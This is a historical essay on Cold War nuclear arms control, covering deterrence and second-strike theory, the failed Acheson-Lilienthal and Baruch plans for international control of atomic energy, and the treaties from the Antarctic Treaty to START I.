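# Why Cold War nuclear arms control restrained weapons only partly, and what that suggests for governing transformative technologies

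## What nuclear arms control is and what it set out to do

Nuclear arms control is the practice by which potential enemies limit the number, type, location and testing of their nuclear weapons. The United States and the Soviet Union did most of it, from the late 1950s to the Soviet collapse in 1991. A 1946 American plan to put atomic energy under an international authority was never adopted, and the agreements that followed were narrower. They included a ban on tests in the atmosphere (1963), a treaty to stop more states from acquiring nuclear weapons (1968), ceilings on long-range missiles and tight limits on defences against them (1972), the abolition of one class of missile (1987) and the first large cuts in long-range forces (1991). For most of those years, both governments kept building better weapons, and often more of them.

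### What the bomb and the missile changed

A fission bomb, the kind the United States dropped on Hiroshima and Nagasaki in 1945, gets its energy from a chain reaction that splits uranium or plutonium nuclei. The Nagasaki bomb exploded with the force of about 20,000 tons of TNT, or 20 kilotons. A hydrogen bomb uses a fission explosion to make light nuclei fuse, and it can be vastly more powerful. The United States tested its first such device in 1952 and the Soviet Union in 1953. The mathematician Donald Brennan wrote in Daedalus' *Arms Control* (1960), an early handbook of the field, that both countries by then lived with weapons about a thousand times as powerful as the Nagasaki bomb. One of these could reduce an ordinary frame house to rubble twelve miles away, and its radioactive fallout could kill unprotected people over several thousand square miles.

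The main novelty of the atomic bomb was how quickly it could destroy. In *Implications for Military Policy*, the American strategist Bernard Brodie (1946) pointed out that TNT and incendiaries could destroy a city just as effectively, but the atomic bomb would "concentrate the violence in terms of time". Under conventional bombing, a country had months or years to shoot down aircraft, move its factories and mobilise its army. A war fought with atomic bombs might be over in days. Brodie was still thinking of aeroplanes and put rockets with a range of thousands of miles far in the future, but they arrived little more than a decade later. A long-range missile flies between the United States and Russia in about half an hour, so a government that saw an attack coming, or believed it saw one, had minutes to decide what to do.

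If neither side could hope to block such an attack, the remaining protection was the threat to retaliate. Brodie argued that an aggressor who feared retaliation would find no victory worth the damage, even if retaliation was only likely enough rather than certain. It would therefore make "relatively little difference" if one power had more bombs than the other, a conclusion at odds with most military history. The chief purpose of armed forces, which had been to win wars, would now be to avert them.

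The argument holds only if enough weapons survive an attack to retaliate with. Strategists call this a second-strike capability, meaning forces that can absorb a nuclear attack and still hit back because they sit under concrete, keep moving or hide at sea. Robert McNamara, the US Secretary of Defense from 1961 to 1968, defined the opposite, a first-strike capability, as the power to eliminate the other side's retaliatory forces. As long as both rivals have a secure second strike, neither gains by shooting first. If one of them loses it, both have reason to strike first in a crisis, the stronger to destroy its rival's retaliatory forces and the weaker to fire its missiles before they are destroyed.

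McNamara's staff tried to work out how much retaliation was enough. They settled on the ability to kill 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and destroy half of Soviet industry after a Soviet attack, and called it "assured destruction". According to the State Department's *Editorial Note* on the planning of those years, they estimated that a hundred one-megaton warheads (each equal to a million tons of TNT) would kill about 37 million people, 15 percent of the population, and destroy 59 percent of industry. Two hundred would kill 21 percent of the population and destroy 72 percent of industry. The second hundred would therefore add only 13 percentage points of industrial damage, and further warheads would add even less.

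The United States nevertheless had far more than a few hundred. McNamara (1967), in the *"Mutual Deterrence" Speech*, said that it had over 2,200 weapons on alert alone, and that 400 of them would destroy more than a third of the Soviet population and half of its industry. Planners kept part of the excess because they assumed what McNamara called a "worst plausible case", in which a surprise attack would destroy some American weapons and Soviet defences would stop others. The extra weapons therefore helped to protect the second strike, but they could not give the United States a way to win once the Soviet Union had a secure second strike too.

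### Three words that people confuse

The standard definition of arms control comes from the economist Thomas Schelling and the political scientist Morton Halperin, in their 1961 book *Strategy and Arms Control*. As Vaynman explains in *Enemies in Agreement*, the term covers all military cooperation between potential enemies that aims to make war less likely, limit its scope and violence if it comes, or lower the political and economic costs of preparing for it. Schelling and Halperin started from the observation that the military relationship with an enemy is "not one of pure conflict and opposition", in a passage reprinted in Arms Control Wonk's *Defining Arms Control* (2009). Neither superpower wanted a false alarm to start a war, and both were paying for weapons that cancelled each other out.

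Arms control requires neither trust nor a treaty. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) suggested that rivals would reach a real understanding more easily if they admitted their distrust. He cited ancient despots, who exchanged hostages and drank from the same glass. When he wrote, both superpowers had stopped nuclear tests for some time without signing anything, each apparently because it expected the other to resume testing if it did. Vaynman counts only written agreements and finds about 225 since 1713, slightly more than the number of wars between states.

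Disarmament means reducing or abolishing weapons as a goal in itself. Arms control may include disarmament, but Brennan wrote in Daedalus that it can also allow an increase in some weapons if that makes both sides safer. Nonproliferation means preventing the spread of nuclear weapons to states that lack them. The three overlap in practice. Under the 1968 Non-Proliferation Treaty, for example, states without nuclear weapons gave up the right to acquire them in return for access to civilian nuclear technology and a promise by the nuclear powers to pursue disarmament.

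An example from Schelling shows how much arms control can differ from disarmament. Suppose each of two rivals feels safe as long as the other has no more than twice as many missiles. If each has 200 and both know it, both can stop building, because a dangerous lead would take another 200 missiles and the other side would notice the buildup. If neither knows how many the other has, each must guess high and build to match its guess, and the other then builds more in response. An agreement that only let them count each other's missiles could stop the race at 200 each, saving money and easing fears on both sides without removing any warheads.

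### What treaties could count

Verification, or checking whether a party keeps an agreement, took two main forms in the Cold War. National technical means are the satellites, radars and other sensors a state uses to monitor a rival without the rival's help. On-site inspection means sending people to look at the other side's facilities, which the Soviet Union did not accept in earnest until the 1987 missile treaty.

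What the treaties limited depended largely on what satellites could see. Rose Gottemoeller, who led the American side in the New START negotiations of 2009 and 2010, explains in *U.S.-Russian Nuclear Arms Control Negotiations* that missiles and launchers (the silos, submarine tubes and vehicles that fire them) are visible from above, and that a rival can count them as their owner destroys them. A warhead that comes off its missile goes into a storehouse, where a rival can't count it, and neither government has been willing to let foreign inspectors into its sensitive warhead facilities. Gottemoeller calls a verified way to eliminate warheads the "holy grail" of future treaties. Schelling had already noted in 1960 that the methods that give a rival honest figures may also give it more strategic information than the other side can tolerate, such as where to aim.

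The number of launchers was a fair measure of striking power while each missile carried one warhead. MIRVs (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles) changed that by letting one missile carry several warheads and send each to a separate target. In a hypothetical example, two states each have 200 warheads on 20 missiles, each missile sits in its own silo, and it takes two warheads to be sure of destroying a silo. The side that strikes first can destroy all 20 of its rival's missiles with 40 warheads, the load of four missiles, and still have 160 left. If both sides instead put their 200 warheads on 200 single-warhead missiles, an attacker would need 400 warheads to destroy every silo. Firing all 200 would leave the attacker with none and its rival with 100.

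The number of warheads is the same in both cases, but striking first is an advantage only in the former. Henry Kissinger, who helped negotiate the 1972 launcher limits as national security adviser, conceded in Time's *A New Approach to Arms Control* that multiple warheads gave the advantage back to the attacker even when both sides had equal numbers of missiles and warheads. For the same reason, arms controllers favoured missile submarines over other weapons. An enemy could not find them, and in Schelling's day their warheads were too small and inaccurate to threaten the enemy's silos.

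Anti-ballistic missiles, or ABMs, are weapons that shoot down incoming missiles. The American design of the mid-1960s had one interceptor to meet warheads above the atmosphere and a faster one to hit any that got through. McNamara's *Draft Memorandum From Secretary of Defense McNamara to President Johnson*, from late 1966, gives the case for restricting them. It argues that the Soviet Union, like the United States, needed a secure deterrent, so it would respond to an American ABM system by adding missiles until enough warheads could again get through. Both countries would spend a fortune and neither would be safer. The memorandum also illustrates this kind of response, because it lists a new American missile with three MIRVs among the measures to preserve the US deterrent as the Soviet Union built an ABM system around Moscow. Still, restricting a defense seems perverse, and Soviet leaders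 were baffled when the United States first proposed it in 1967.

### Success by which measure?

Schelling and Halperin's aims can conflict. In the MIRV example, the safer arrangement needs 180 more missiles and silos on each side, so it makes war less likely but costs more. Schelling accepted this, and complained that officials still talked as though disarmament could only save money. The conflict between preventing war and limiting its damage is deeper. If the best weapons are those that can survive an attack but cannot destroy the enemy's missiles, then they are weapons for killing people in cities, and a war that happened anyway would be as bad as a war could be. ABMs were meant to save some of those people, but McNamara argued that they would not, because the Soviet Union would build more missiles to compensate. Brennan was not persuaded and broke with the other arms controllers over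 their opposition to missile defence. They disagreed largely about how the Soviet Union would respond.

People have also wanted different things from the same treaties. John Maurer's *The Purposes of Arms Control* separates three purposes and traces each to a belief about why wars happen. Those who blame the arms industry and the military cultures around it want disarmament. Those who blame weapons that reward the first shot want stability, which means limiting those weapons and tolerating the rest. Those who blame aggressive states want advantage, which means terms that restrict those states more than peaceful ones. These purposes lead to different judgments of the 1972 agreements, which froze launchers at roughly equal numbers and banned nationwide missile defences but did not limit MIRVs. Someone who wants disarmament sees no real reduction. Someone who wants stability sees a success on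 defences and a serious failure on warheads. Someone who wants advantage asks which country would have gained more from what the treaties stopped.

Cameron (2020) argues in *What History Can Teach* that the superpowers used arms control to settle the political disputes most likely to lead them into war, above all over Germany, and to keep other states from getting the bomb. Measured against these aims, the weapons themselves matter less, and new American weapons could even help by reassuring allies who might otherwise have built their own. This view explains some things that the stability view cannot, but it also makes failure harder to recognise, because almost any arms programme can count as reassuring someone.

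Of these measures, stability has the best-developed theory, but it is still awkward to apply. Schelling conceded that weapons are seldom clearly stabilizing or destabilizing, and that a satellite that gives friendly warning one year may aid a surprise attack the next. The terms also varied in meaning: Brennan used "first-strike force" for weapons too exposed to survive an attack, while McNamara used "first-strike capability" for the power to disarm an enemy. The strategist who coined the first-strike distinction complained, in RAND's *Critique of a Brookings Agenda for the Nation on Military Strategy*, that such concepts "bristle with ambiguities".

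By the mid-1980s Schelling thought arms control had gone wrong. He called the 1972 treaty on missile defences "not merely the high point but the end point of successful arms control" (quoted in Arms Control Wonk's *What Went Wrong with Arms Control?*, 2013), and thought negotiators had since haggled over numbers and neglected what the weapons could do. Michael Krepon, who wrote the 2013 commentary, agreed about the neglect but thought numbers still mattered, partly because visible reductions help hold the Non-Proliferation Treaty together.

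The United States and the Soviet Union capped launchers while the warheads on them multiplied, and gave up most missile defence while their missiles grew more accurate. They stopped testing in the air but continued underground. Pessimists conclude from this uneven record that the two powers gave up only what they did not much want. Optimists answer that even these partial limits kept a dangerous rivalry from getting worse. The two camps disagree about why restraint went no further, and about what the powers would have built and risked without it.

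## The failed attempt to put atomic energy under an international authority, 1944–1951

The first proposals for controlling the bomb came before anyone had built one. The Danish physicist Niels Bohr met the British Prime Minister, Winston Churchill, in May 1944 and President Franklin Roosevelt that August. Bohr urged both to tell the Soviet Union about the Manhattan Project, the secret American programme to build the bomb, and to open talks on international control, under which an international authority would oversee atomic materials and plants. He warned Roosevelt in a memorandum that an arms race would otherwise follow. He wanted a full exchange of information, cooperation among scientists and some "guarantee of common security". Zaidi and Dafoe (2021), in *International Control of Powerful Technology*, a study of the years 1944 to 1951, note that he offered no details on inspection, the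 order of steps or what to do with existing weapons. Bohr left the meeting with Roosevelt thinking he had made a good impression, but Roosevelt saw him mainly as a possible security risk.

Vannevar Bush and James Conant, two of the government's senior science administrators, made a similar case in September 1944. They expected the American and British lead to last three or four years, according to Atomic Archive's *The Manhattan Project*, and thought that only international agreements against secret research and surprise attack could protect the country after that. Their memorandum went to the Secretary of War, Henry Stimson, whose position kept changing. In December 1944 he wanted Soviet concessions, such as political liberalisation at home, in return for atomic information. By September 1945 he was proposing a simple "covenant", in which the Soviet Union would not build a bomb and the West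 would share peaceful uses of atomic energy and not use its own bombs. His proposal had no provision for checking compliance or punishing a breach, and some of his colleagues thought he meant to give the Soviets the bomb.

In November 1945, three months after Hiroshima, the United States, Britain and Canada called for international control of atomic energy. The Soviet Union agreed in December to a United Nations commission. The General Assembly set up the UN Atomic Energy Commission in January 1946 and told it to propose ways of removing atomic weapons from national armaments, with safeguards against cheating. Soviet negotiators had already secured a clause making the commission answer to the Security Council on security matters (Wu 1972, *The Baruch Plan*). Each of the Council's five permanent members could veto its decisions, so no plan could pass there without Soviet consent.

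### Why the American consultants would not rely on inspection

The United States now needed a plan to put before the commission. A State Department committee under Dean Acheson asked five consultants to draft one. Their chairman was David Lilienthal, who ran the Tennessee Valley Authority, a federal power and development agency. Their leading scientist was J. Robert Oppenheimer, who had directed the laboratory that designed the bomb. They finished in seven weeks, and the result became known as the Acheson-Lilienthal Report.

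The consultants began with the most common idea, which was to outlaw the bomb and send inspectors to enforce the ban. *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues, 1946) explains why they gave it up. Peaceful and military programmes use the same mines, reactors and separation plants for most of the process, so inspectors would have to work out what a legal plant was for. A single plant for concentrating the explosive form of uranium might need 300 inspectors, who would have to question staff of every rank as well as read instruments. Good scientists would not want a job that consisted of policing other people, and without them the inspectors could easily miss a factory that worked on a new principle. Countries that kept their own plants would also go on suspecting one another, which would give them a reason to start secret programmes.

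The Acheson–Lilienthal Report proposed transferring all dangerous atomic work from nations to a UN body, the Atomic Development Authority. The Authority would own or lease all useful deposits of uranium and thorium, and would mine and refine the ore. Control of uranium was essential because it was the only plentiful natural material that could sustain a chain reaction. The Authority would also run the separation plants and the reactors that produced explosive material, and only it could do research on atomic explosives. States and companies could do the rest under licence, including work with research reactors, radioactive isotopes for medicine and industry, and eventually power stations running on fuel leased from the Authority.

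Inspection would then become much simpler. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else's uranium mine would be a violation, and inspectors would not have to prove what its owner intended. The consultants expected that only raw materials would need large-scale inspection. If the Authority suspected a hidden plant, it might take its evidence to an international court and ask for access.

The Authority could not defend its plants against the country they stood in. The consultants therefore wanted to spread plants and stockpiles among several countries, in what they called a strategic balance. If one government seized the plants on its territory, the others would have a clear warning and could take over the plants on their own. The scheme would give them time to react, but it could not physically stop a determined state from building a bomb.

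Some of the technical assumptions were shaky. The consultants hoped to "denature" reactor fuel by mixing in another isotope of the same element, making the fuel useless as an explosive unless somebody removed the added isotope. They thought a country that diverted the fuel of one power reactor might need two or three years to make a few weapons from it. According to the State Department's *The Acheson-Lilienthal Report* (1946), public doubts led General Leslie Groves, head of the Manhattan Project, to convene a group of the project's scientists within weeks to re-examine the question. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that the idea was highly speculative and did not work out. Uranium also turned out to be less scarce than people had believed. Summerscales points out in *The Race to Nonproliferation* (2026) that by the 1950s prospectors had found so much of it that nobody could hope to control all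 the mines. An Authority founded in 1946 would have run into both problems within a few years.

The consultants left most of the timetable to negotiation, but they insisted that the survey and control of raw materials come first. The United States would release its knowledge gradually, starting with enough theory for the UN to judge the plan and ending with the design of the bomb. Acheson's committee estimated that the initial disclosures might save a well-equipped rival up to one year out of five. It also stressed that the plan did not oblige the United States to stop making bombs at once. If the arrangement broke down midway, Barnard and colleagues wrote, the country would be "in a favorable position with regard to atomic weapons". That advantage reassured Washington, but it was also what the Soviet Union objected to.

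### What Baruch changed

President Harry Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because Congress and conservatives trusted him. Baruch refused to be a "messenger boy" for somebody else's report and wrote his own version, which he read to the commission on 14 June 1946. His version kept the Authority and its control of dangerous plants but left more mining and refining to private industry. He also warned that the public had overestimated denaturing.

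Baruch's main addition was punishment for violations. His speech, printed in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan* (1946), lists the offences for which the treaty should fix penalties, including possessing a bomb, seizing one of the Authority's plants and interfering with the Authority's work. No permanent member of the Security Council would have a veto over the penalties. The United States would stop making bombs and dispose of those it had only when the control system was working and the penalties were in place.

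Baruch defended the change by arguing that enforcement had to be fast. He estimated that a government that seized one of the Authority's plants could have a bomb within twelve months, or sooner if it had prepared in secret, and said that the bomb "does not wait upon debate". Fairness was also at issue, because a great power that could veto its own punishment would in effect be exempt from the treaty.

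Acheson, the columnist Walter Lippmann and the Secretary of Commerce, Henry Wallace, thought that the veto hardly mattered. If a great power broke the treaty, the other signatories could act without the Security Council, and the only sanction likely to work was war, which abolishing the veto would not make any easier to fight. The Soviet government, however, saw the veto as its main protection in an organisation where the United States and its allies had a majority. Dmitrii Skobel'tsyn, a physicist who advised the Soviet delegation, expected any international control body to be "in reality, probably… American". Baruch was therefore demanding a major concession from the Soviets that would gain the Americans very little. Zaidi and Dafoe suggest that he had oversold the issue to the American public and could no longer easily back down.

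### Gromyko's reply and Wallace's two cards

Five days later, the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed a plan that reversed the order. *Draft international convention to prohibit the production and employment of weapons* (Gromyko, 1946) would have banned atomic weapons first and required states to destroy existing ones within three months of the treaty taking effect. Each state would have punished violators under its own laws. Two committees under the Security Council would have organised the exchange of information and monitored compliance, and the Council's permanent members would have kept their veto.

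Only the United States had atomic bombs, and the Soviet plan would have required it to destroy them before it could reliably find out whether the Soviet Union was building its own. When critics complained that the plan had no international enforcement, Gromyko answered that the Security Council could impose sanctions and that the importance of inspection "was greatly exaggerated", as the N.Z. Press Association's *Atomic Energy Control* paraphrased him. But the Soviet Union could veto any sanctions against itself, so his answer gave the Americans little assurance.

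In a letter to Truman that became public in September 1946, Wallace explained why Moscow was unlikely to accept the American order of steps either. The Soviet Union had only "two cards" to bargain with: the Americans did not know how far its atomic research had got or how much uranium and thorium it had. The United States had a stockpile of bombs, working plants, long-range bombers and bases around half the globe. Under Baruch's plan, Wallace wrote, the Soviets would have to show both cards immediately, and the Americans would then "decide whether we want to continue to play the game".

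The objection holds up well. If the talks had collapsed after the survey of raw materials, the United States would still have had its bombs and would also have learned where Soviet uranium was. The Soviet Union would have given up its secrecy in return for some scientific theory. Zaidi and Dafoe describe this as a hidden American veto, since the United States could walk away after the early stages while losing little. They count the early survey among the features of Baruch's plan, but the Acheson-Lilienthal consultants had also put raw materials first, so a milder negotiator using the consultants' text would have met the same objection.

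The survey's findings would also have had military value. American planners in the late 1940s struggled to choose targets in the Soviet Union because they knew so little about it, and several prominent generals, including Henry Arnold and Curtis LeMay, favoured using force before the Soviets got the bomb. A Soviet leader could reasonably fear that a survey of mines and plants would become a target list. The same conflict between transparency and security troubled later negotiations. *Pravda*, the Communist Party newspaper, raised another grievance when it asked why the Americans should go on making bombs through most of the transition.

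Baruch called Wallace's account of the Baruch Plan "misinformation or complete distortion". Wallace replied that Baruch's "stern and inflexible" stance had caused the impasse, according to the notes to *Telephone Message from Bernard Baruch for Eleanor Roosevelt*. By then Truman had demanded Wallace's resignation.

### The vote and the end of the talks

Soviet diplomats shifted their position a little that autumn. In October, Skobel'tsyn warned his superiors that the Soviet position was weak because it seemed to oppose verification altogether. On 29 October the foreign minister, Vyacheslav Molotov, attacked Baruch's plan in the General Assembly as a device for keeping the American monopoly. Nine days later he asked Stalin for permission to propose permanent international control, with special inspection bodies, within the Security Council system, and Stalin agreed. The historian David Holloway,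 who describes their cables in the Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan*, thinks the two men wanted a coherent alternative that would deny the United States any political gain from its monopoly. In his view, their careful wording does not show that they expected or even wanted an agreement.

At the end of December the commission adopted a report based on Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining. The report kept the ban on using the veto to protect a deliberate violator. Truman called the result "a tribute to the fairness of our proposal". The vote also gave the Soviets an idea of the majorities they could expect inside the Authority. The plan went no further because the Soviet Union could block it in the Security Council.

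Talks continued for almost three more years. The commission reported in May 1948 that it was deadlocked, and that November Soviet diplomats received instructions to reject proposed production quotas unless they came with a ban on the weapons. The discussions stopped in November 1949, about three months after the first Soviet atomic test. The American stockpile grew from 13 bombs at the end of 1947 to more than 100 in 1949. By 1950 and 1951 officials in Washington were talking more openly about preventive war, though Acheson, by then Secretary of State, was among those who had serious concerns about it. The International Atomic Energy Agency, which governments eventually set up in 1957, had powers of oversight but no monopoly over mines or dangerous plants.

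### Was there a deal to lose?

Zaidi and Dafoe judge that the failure had more than enough causes, so removing one would not have saved the plan. They put most weight on the structural obstacles. No order of stages was safe for both a country with bombs and a country without them, and Stalin would have seen inspection thorough enough to satisfy the Americans as a threat to the survival of his state.

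American support was also thin. The Army had discharged nearly seven million people by April 1946, and many officials saw the bomb as the counterweight to Soviet troops in Europe. They also expected to keep their monopoly for a long time. Groves usually said the Soviets would need twenty years to build a bomb, but they took four. He based his forecast partly on his effort to buy up the world's uranium, and he claimed in December 1945 to control 97 percent of its output. He kept this effort secret, so few people could question the forecast. The forecast gave officials who believed it little reason to trade the monopoly away, and Baruch preferred no deal to one with substantial American concessions.

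In August 1945 Stalin ordered a crash programme to build a bomb, and he did not want foreign inspectors in the Soviet Union. Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb".

The policymaking was also confused. One American war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs when the country had about seven, and Truman was shocked to learn in 1947 how few there were. The State Department and Baruch fought over who should advise him. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that better-informed officials would have reached an agreement, and this seems right, since clearer thinking would not have solved the problem of the stages. They also say the structural obstacles helped cause both the confusion and the lack of support. The causes are therefore less independent than they appear when listed, and much of the argument that the failure was "overdetermined"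 depends on those obstacles and on Stalin.

There are good criticisms of how the Americans negotiated, but they do not show that a better offer would have succeeded, because even the Acheson-Lilienthal Report would have sent foreign geologists across Soviet territory while the United States kept its bombs. Summerscales writes that the Soviets were cautiously interested in that report but rejected Baruch's plan at once, which supports the view that the United States missed a chance. Oppenheimer argued in 1948 that Soviet non-cooperation was an essential but incomplete explanation for the failure. He complained that the United States had never raised the matter directly with the top Soviet leaders, and that it had preached openness while guarding its secrets. Wu likewise faults American negotiators for relying too much on a technical scheme and paying too little attention to what the Soviets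 needed.

The years before Hiroshima are harder to judge because most of the evidence that Stalin would have refused dates from after August 1945, when he had seen what the bomb could do. That evidence cannot settle how he would have responded to the approach Bohr wanted in 1944. An early approach might have reduced the suspicion, but Bohr had no plan for inspection or for the order of steps, and negotiators would soon have needed one. It is also unclear whether Roosevelt would have done better than Truman if he had lived. The historians Campbell Craig and Sergey Radchenko, whom Zaidi and Dafoe cite, think that Truman was at first more inclined to cooperate with the Soviets than Roosevelt had been at the end.

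The American records behind this account are much better than the Soviet ones. Zaidi and Dafoe say they concentrated on the United States because historians have written relatively little about the Soviet side. The cables that Holloway describes come mostly from the last three months of 1946, when positions had already hardened, and Gromyko, who had taken part in the events, was recalling them in old age.

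The other difficulty is that this happened only once. Zaidi and Dafoe accept that a single large shock could have changed the outcome, so they draw their lessons more from how people made decisions along the way than from the result. They mention one possible shock, citing the historian Vladislav Zubok's speculation that if Stalin had died in the autumn of 1945, his successors might have been more accommodating. They class this among the "most distant counterfactuals", alongside a less expansionist Soviet Union and equal military strength on both sides. But the death of a man in his sixties is a much smaller departure from what happened than either of those. The evidence supports a narrower claim than "overdetermined" may suggest, which is that redrafting the plan would probably not have been enough with Stalin in power and the Americans already holding the bomb.

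## The treaties of 1959–1991: what each limited and what it left free

The United States and the Soviet Union kept proposing disarmament after the Baruch Plan failed, often in schemes that covered every kind of weapon. As the National Security Archive notes in *We can't go on the way we are*, neither government let diplomacy override its military posture, and most of the nuclear disarmament offers of the 1950s and 1960s were not negotiable. Their agreements were partial measures until 1968, ceilings in the 1970s and reductions only from 1987.

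### Why negotiators gave up on abolition

By 1955 the American and Soviet governments had both admitted that they could not verify the abolition of nuclear weapons. That March, according to a chronology of the talks published by ICAAD, a human-rights organisation, American negotiators told a UN subcommittee that the difficulty of "accounting fully for all past production of nuclear materials" cast doubt on any foreseeable plan to eliminate the weapons. In May the Soviet side said, in a statement quoted in the chronology, that a state could evade international control and organise "clandestine manufacture of atomic and hydrogen weapons".

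Inspectors can monitor a reactor's current production but not its past production. This mattered little in 1946, when the American stockpile was tiny. Gottemoeller puts that stockpile at about 32,000 warheads by the mid-1960s. If inspectors misjudged the material behind a stockpile that size by one percent, its owner could hide about 320 warheads, far more than it would need to intimidate its rivals if every other country had disarmed.

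Governments also had less reason to want abolition. *The evolution of disarmament and arms control thought, 1945-1963*, a thesis on the strategic debates, traces the change to several events, including the end of the American monopoly, the hydrogen bomb and the limited war in Korea. Fear of surprise attack also contributed, and it grew after the Soviet Union launched the first satellite, Sputnik, in 1957. American officials had also come to rely on nuclear weapons to deter the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, from attacking Western Europe with its larger conventional armies. According to a talk published as the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Arms Control in the Cold War*, they lost interest even in pretending that abolition would be a good thing.

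Negotiators kept the earlier language of disarmament in the treaties. The preamble to the 1963 test ban names general and complete disarmament as the parties' "principal aim", but none of the treaty's five articles requires them to give up any weapons.

| Agreement | What it limited | How the parties could check | What it left free |
|---|---|---|---|
| Antarctic Treaty, 1959 | Military bases, weapons tests and nuclear explosions south of 60° S | Inspection anywhere in Antarctica at any time | Forces everywhere else |
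| Test moratorium, 1958–61 | Nuclear tests, through parallel statements | Each side's own sensors | Building and deploying weapons |
| Hotline, 1963 | Nothing; it set up an emergency link | Not needed | All weapons |
| Limited Test Ban Treaty, 1963 | Tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water | No provision in the treaty | Underground tests; all weapons |
| Non-Proliferation Treaty, 1968 | The spread of nuclear weapons to states without them | International inspection of civilian nuclear material in those states | The arsenals of the five recognised nuclear powers |
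| SALT I Interim Agreement, 1972 | US: 1,054 land-based launchers and 656 submarine tubes (up to 710 in exchange for older launchers). USSR: 1,618 and 740 (up to 950) | National technical means | Warheads per missile, bombers, mobile missiles |
| ABM Treaty, 1972 | Two defended sites each (one from 1974), with 100 interceptors per site | National technical means | Modernisation within the limits; early-warning radars on the borders |
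| SALT II, 1979 (never ratified) | 2,400 launchers and bombers each, falling to 2,250; 1,320 with multiple warheads or long-range cruise missiles | National technical means, with counting rules and shared data | Total number of warheads |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | No ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km | On-site inspection and national technical means | Missiles at sea and on aircraft; all longer-range forces |
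| START I, 1991 | About 6,000 deployed long-range warheads each, down from about 12,000 | On-site inspection, data exchange and national technical means | Warheads in storage; short-range weapons |

### Partial measures, 1958–1968

Nuclear weapons were easiest to ban in Antarctica, where nobody kept any. Twelve governments, including the American, Soviet and British, signed *The Antarctic Treaty* (1959), which reserves the continent for peaceful purposes and sets aside disputes over who owns it. Its inspection terms were unusually permissive for the time. Signatories may send their own nationals to inspect any station at any time and fly over any part of the continent. In 1955 the Soviet government had rejected "Open Skies", President Dwight Eisenhower's proposal that the superpowers let each other photograph their territory from the air. It could accept open inspection in Antarctica because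 it had no missiles or factories there to hide.

Nuclear tests were much harder to limit, because both countries were using them to improve their weapons. The Soviet Union announced on 31 March 1958 that it would stop testing if the United States and Britain did the same. The timing infuriated Eisenhower, because the Soviet Union had just finished a series of tests and the Americans were about to begin one. He went ahead with the American series, added tests to it, and announced in August that the United States would pause testing from 31 October. Both sides then tested as fast as they could. The Soviet Union carried out 17 tests in September and October, and Eisenhower tolerated two more that it carried out in the first days of November, after the pause had officially begun.

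*Working with the Adversary* (McDonnell, 2023), a set of case studies for the American research organisation CNA, describes the attempt to turn this pause into a treaty. American experts had expected seismographs to detect underground explosions as small as about five kilotons, but their last tests before the pause suggested the threshold was nearer 20 kilotons, the size of the Nagasaki bomb. To detect smaller explosions, the Americans wanted many more monitoring stations in the Soviet Union and visits to suspicious sites.

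The two sides tried to narrow the treaty until they could agree on it. In April 1959 the United States proposed banning only tests in the atmosphere. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, called this deceptive and offered a limited number of inspections instead. In February 1960 President Eisenhower proposed banning underground tests only if they would register at least 4.75 on the Richter scale. Khrushchev accepted the outline on condition that both sides also halted smaller tests for four or five years without verification, and Eisenhower agreed to two years. They still had to agree on the number of inspections. At Vienna in June 1961 Khrushchev offered the new president, John F. Kennedy, no more than three a year. He was also threatening to cut off Western access to West Berlin, which lay inside East Germany. The Soviet Union resumed testing on 1 September, and the United States followed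 two weeks later.

McDonnell emphasizes most the new seismic data, which led the Americans to demand inspections that the Soviets would not tolerate. This explains well why the pause never became a treaty, but is less convincing on why it ended. The Soviet Union was the first to resume testing, and American intelligence had judged that April that the Soviets had probably not been cheating. McDonnell works mainly from American files and admits being puzzled that Moscow proposed a pause that would have preserved the American lead. The terms were loose, and Eisenhower approved some experiments with a nuclear yield of less than a pound of TNT, which arguably violated the spirit of the pause. Even so, both countries maintained the pause for nearly three years without an inspection system or a signed text.

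In October 1962 the United States and the Soviet Union came close to nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and the slowness of their communications frightened both governments. Each had proposed a direct link earlier that year as part of its plan for general disarmament, but the Soviet proposal could not be separated from the rest of its plan. That December the United States listed the link among several measures that governments could adopt individually. The two sides signed an agreement to establish it on 20 June 1963. According to the Aerospace Corporation's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2021), a reprint of the official text and commentary, the hotline was a pair of teletype terminals connected by a cable through London, Copenhagen, Stockholm and Helsinki, with a radio circuit through Tangier as backup. The United States gave the Soviet Union four sets of machines that printed in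 English and received four sets that printed in Russian.

Kennedy, in *White House Announcement of Agreement To Link Washington and Moscow*, called the hotline agreement a "limited but practical step". It restricted no weapons, but it fits Schelling and Halperin's definition of arms control because it was meant to make accidental war less likely. During the 1967 Arab-Israeli war, the United States used the hotline to prevent a misunderstanding about its fleet's movements in the Mediterranean.

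Less than seven weeks after the hotline agreement, the American, British and Soviet foreign ministers signed the Limited Test Ban Treaty. It bans nuclear explosions in the atmosphere, in outer space and under water, but allows them underground as long as no radioactive debris crosses the border. The text, printed in full in the National Archives' *Test Ban Treaty (1963)*, has no verification clause, and any party can withdraw on three months' notice. Negotiators could do without inspectors because they left out underground tests, which had stalled the earlier talks, and a ban on tests in the air was far easier to monitor from a distance.

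Khrushchev had turned down much the same bargain in 1959, so the terms alone do not explain why he accepted it now. Public alarm over fallout had grown, especially once people learned that strontium-90, a radioactive product of the tests, was getting into children's milk. The Cuban crisis had also persuaded Khrushchev, in Cameron's account, that confrontation had failed. Sokov (2025), in *Lessons Learned and Not Learned from Cold War Arms Control Negotiations*, adds a more practical reason. Delegations had kept meeting through years of deadlock, so the two leaders already had a half-finished treaty when they wanted something to agree on.

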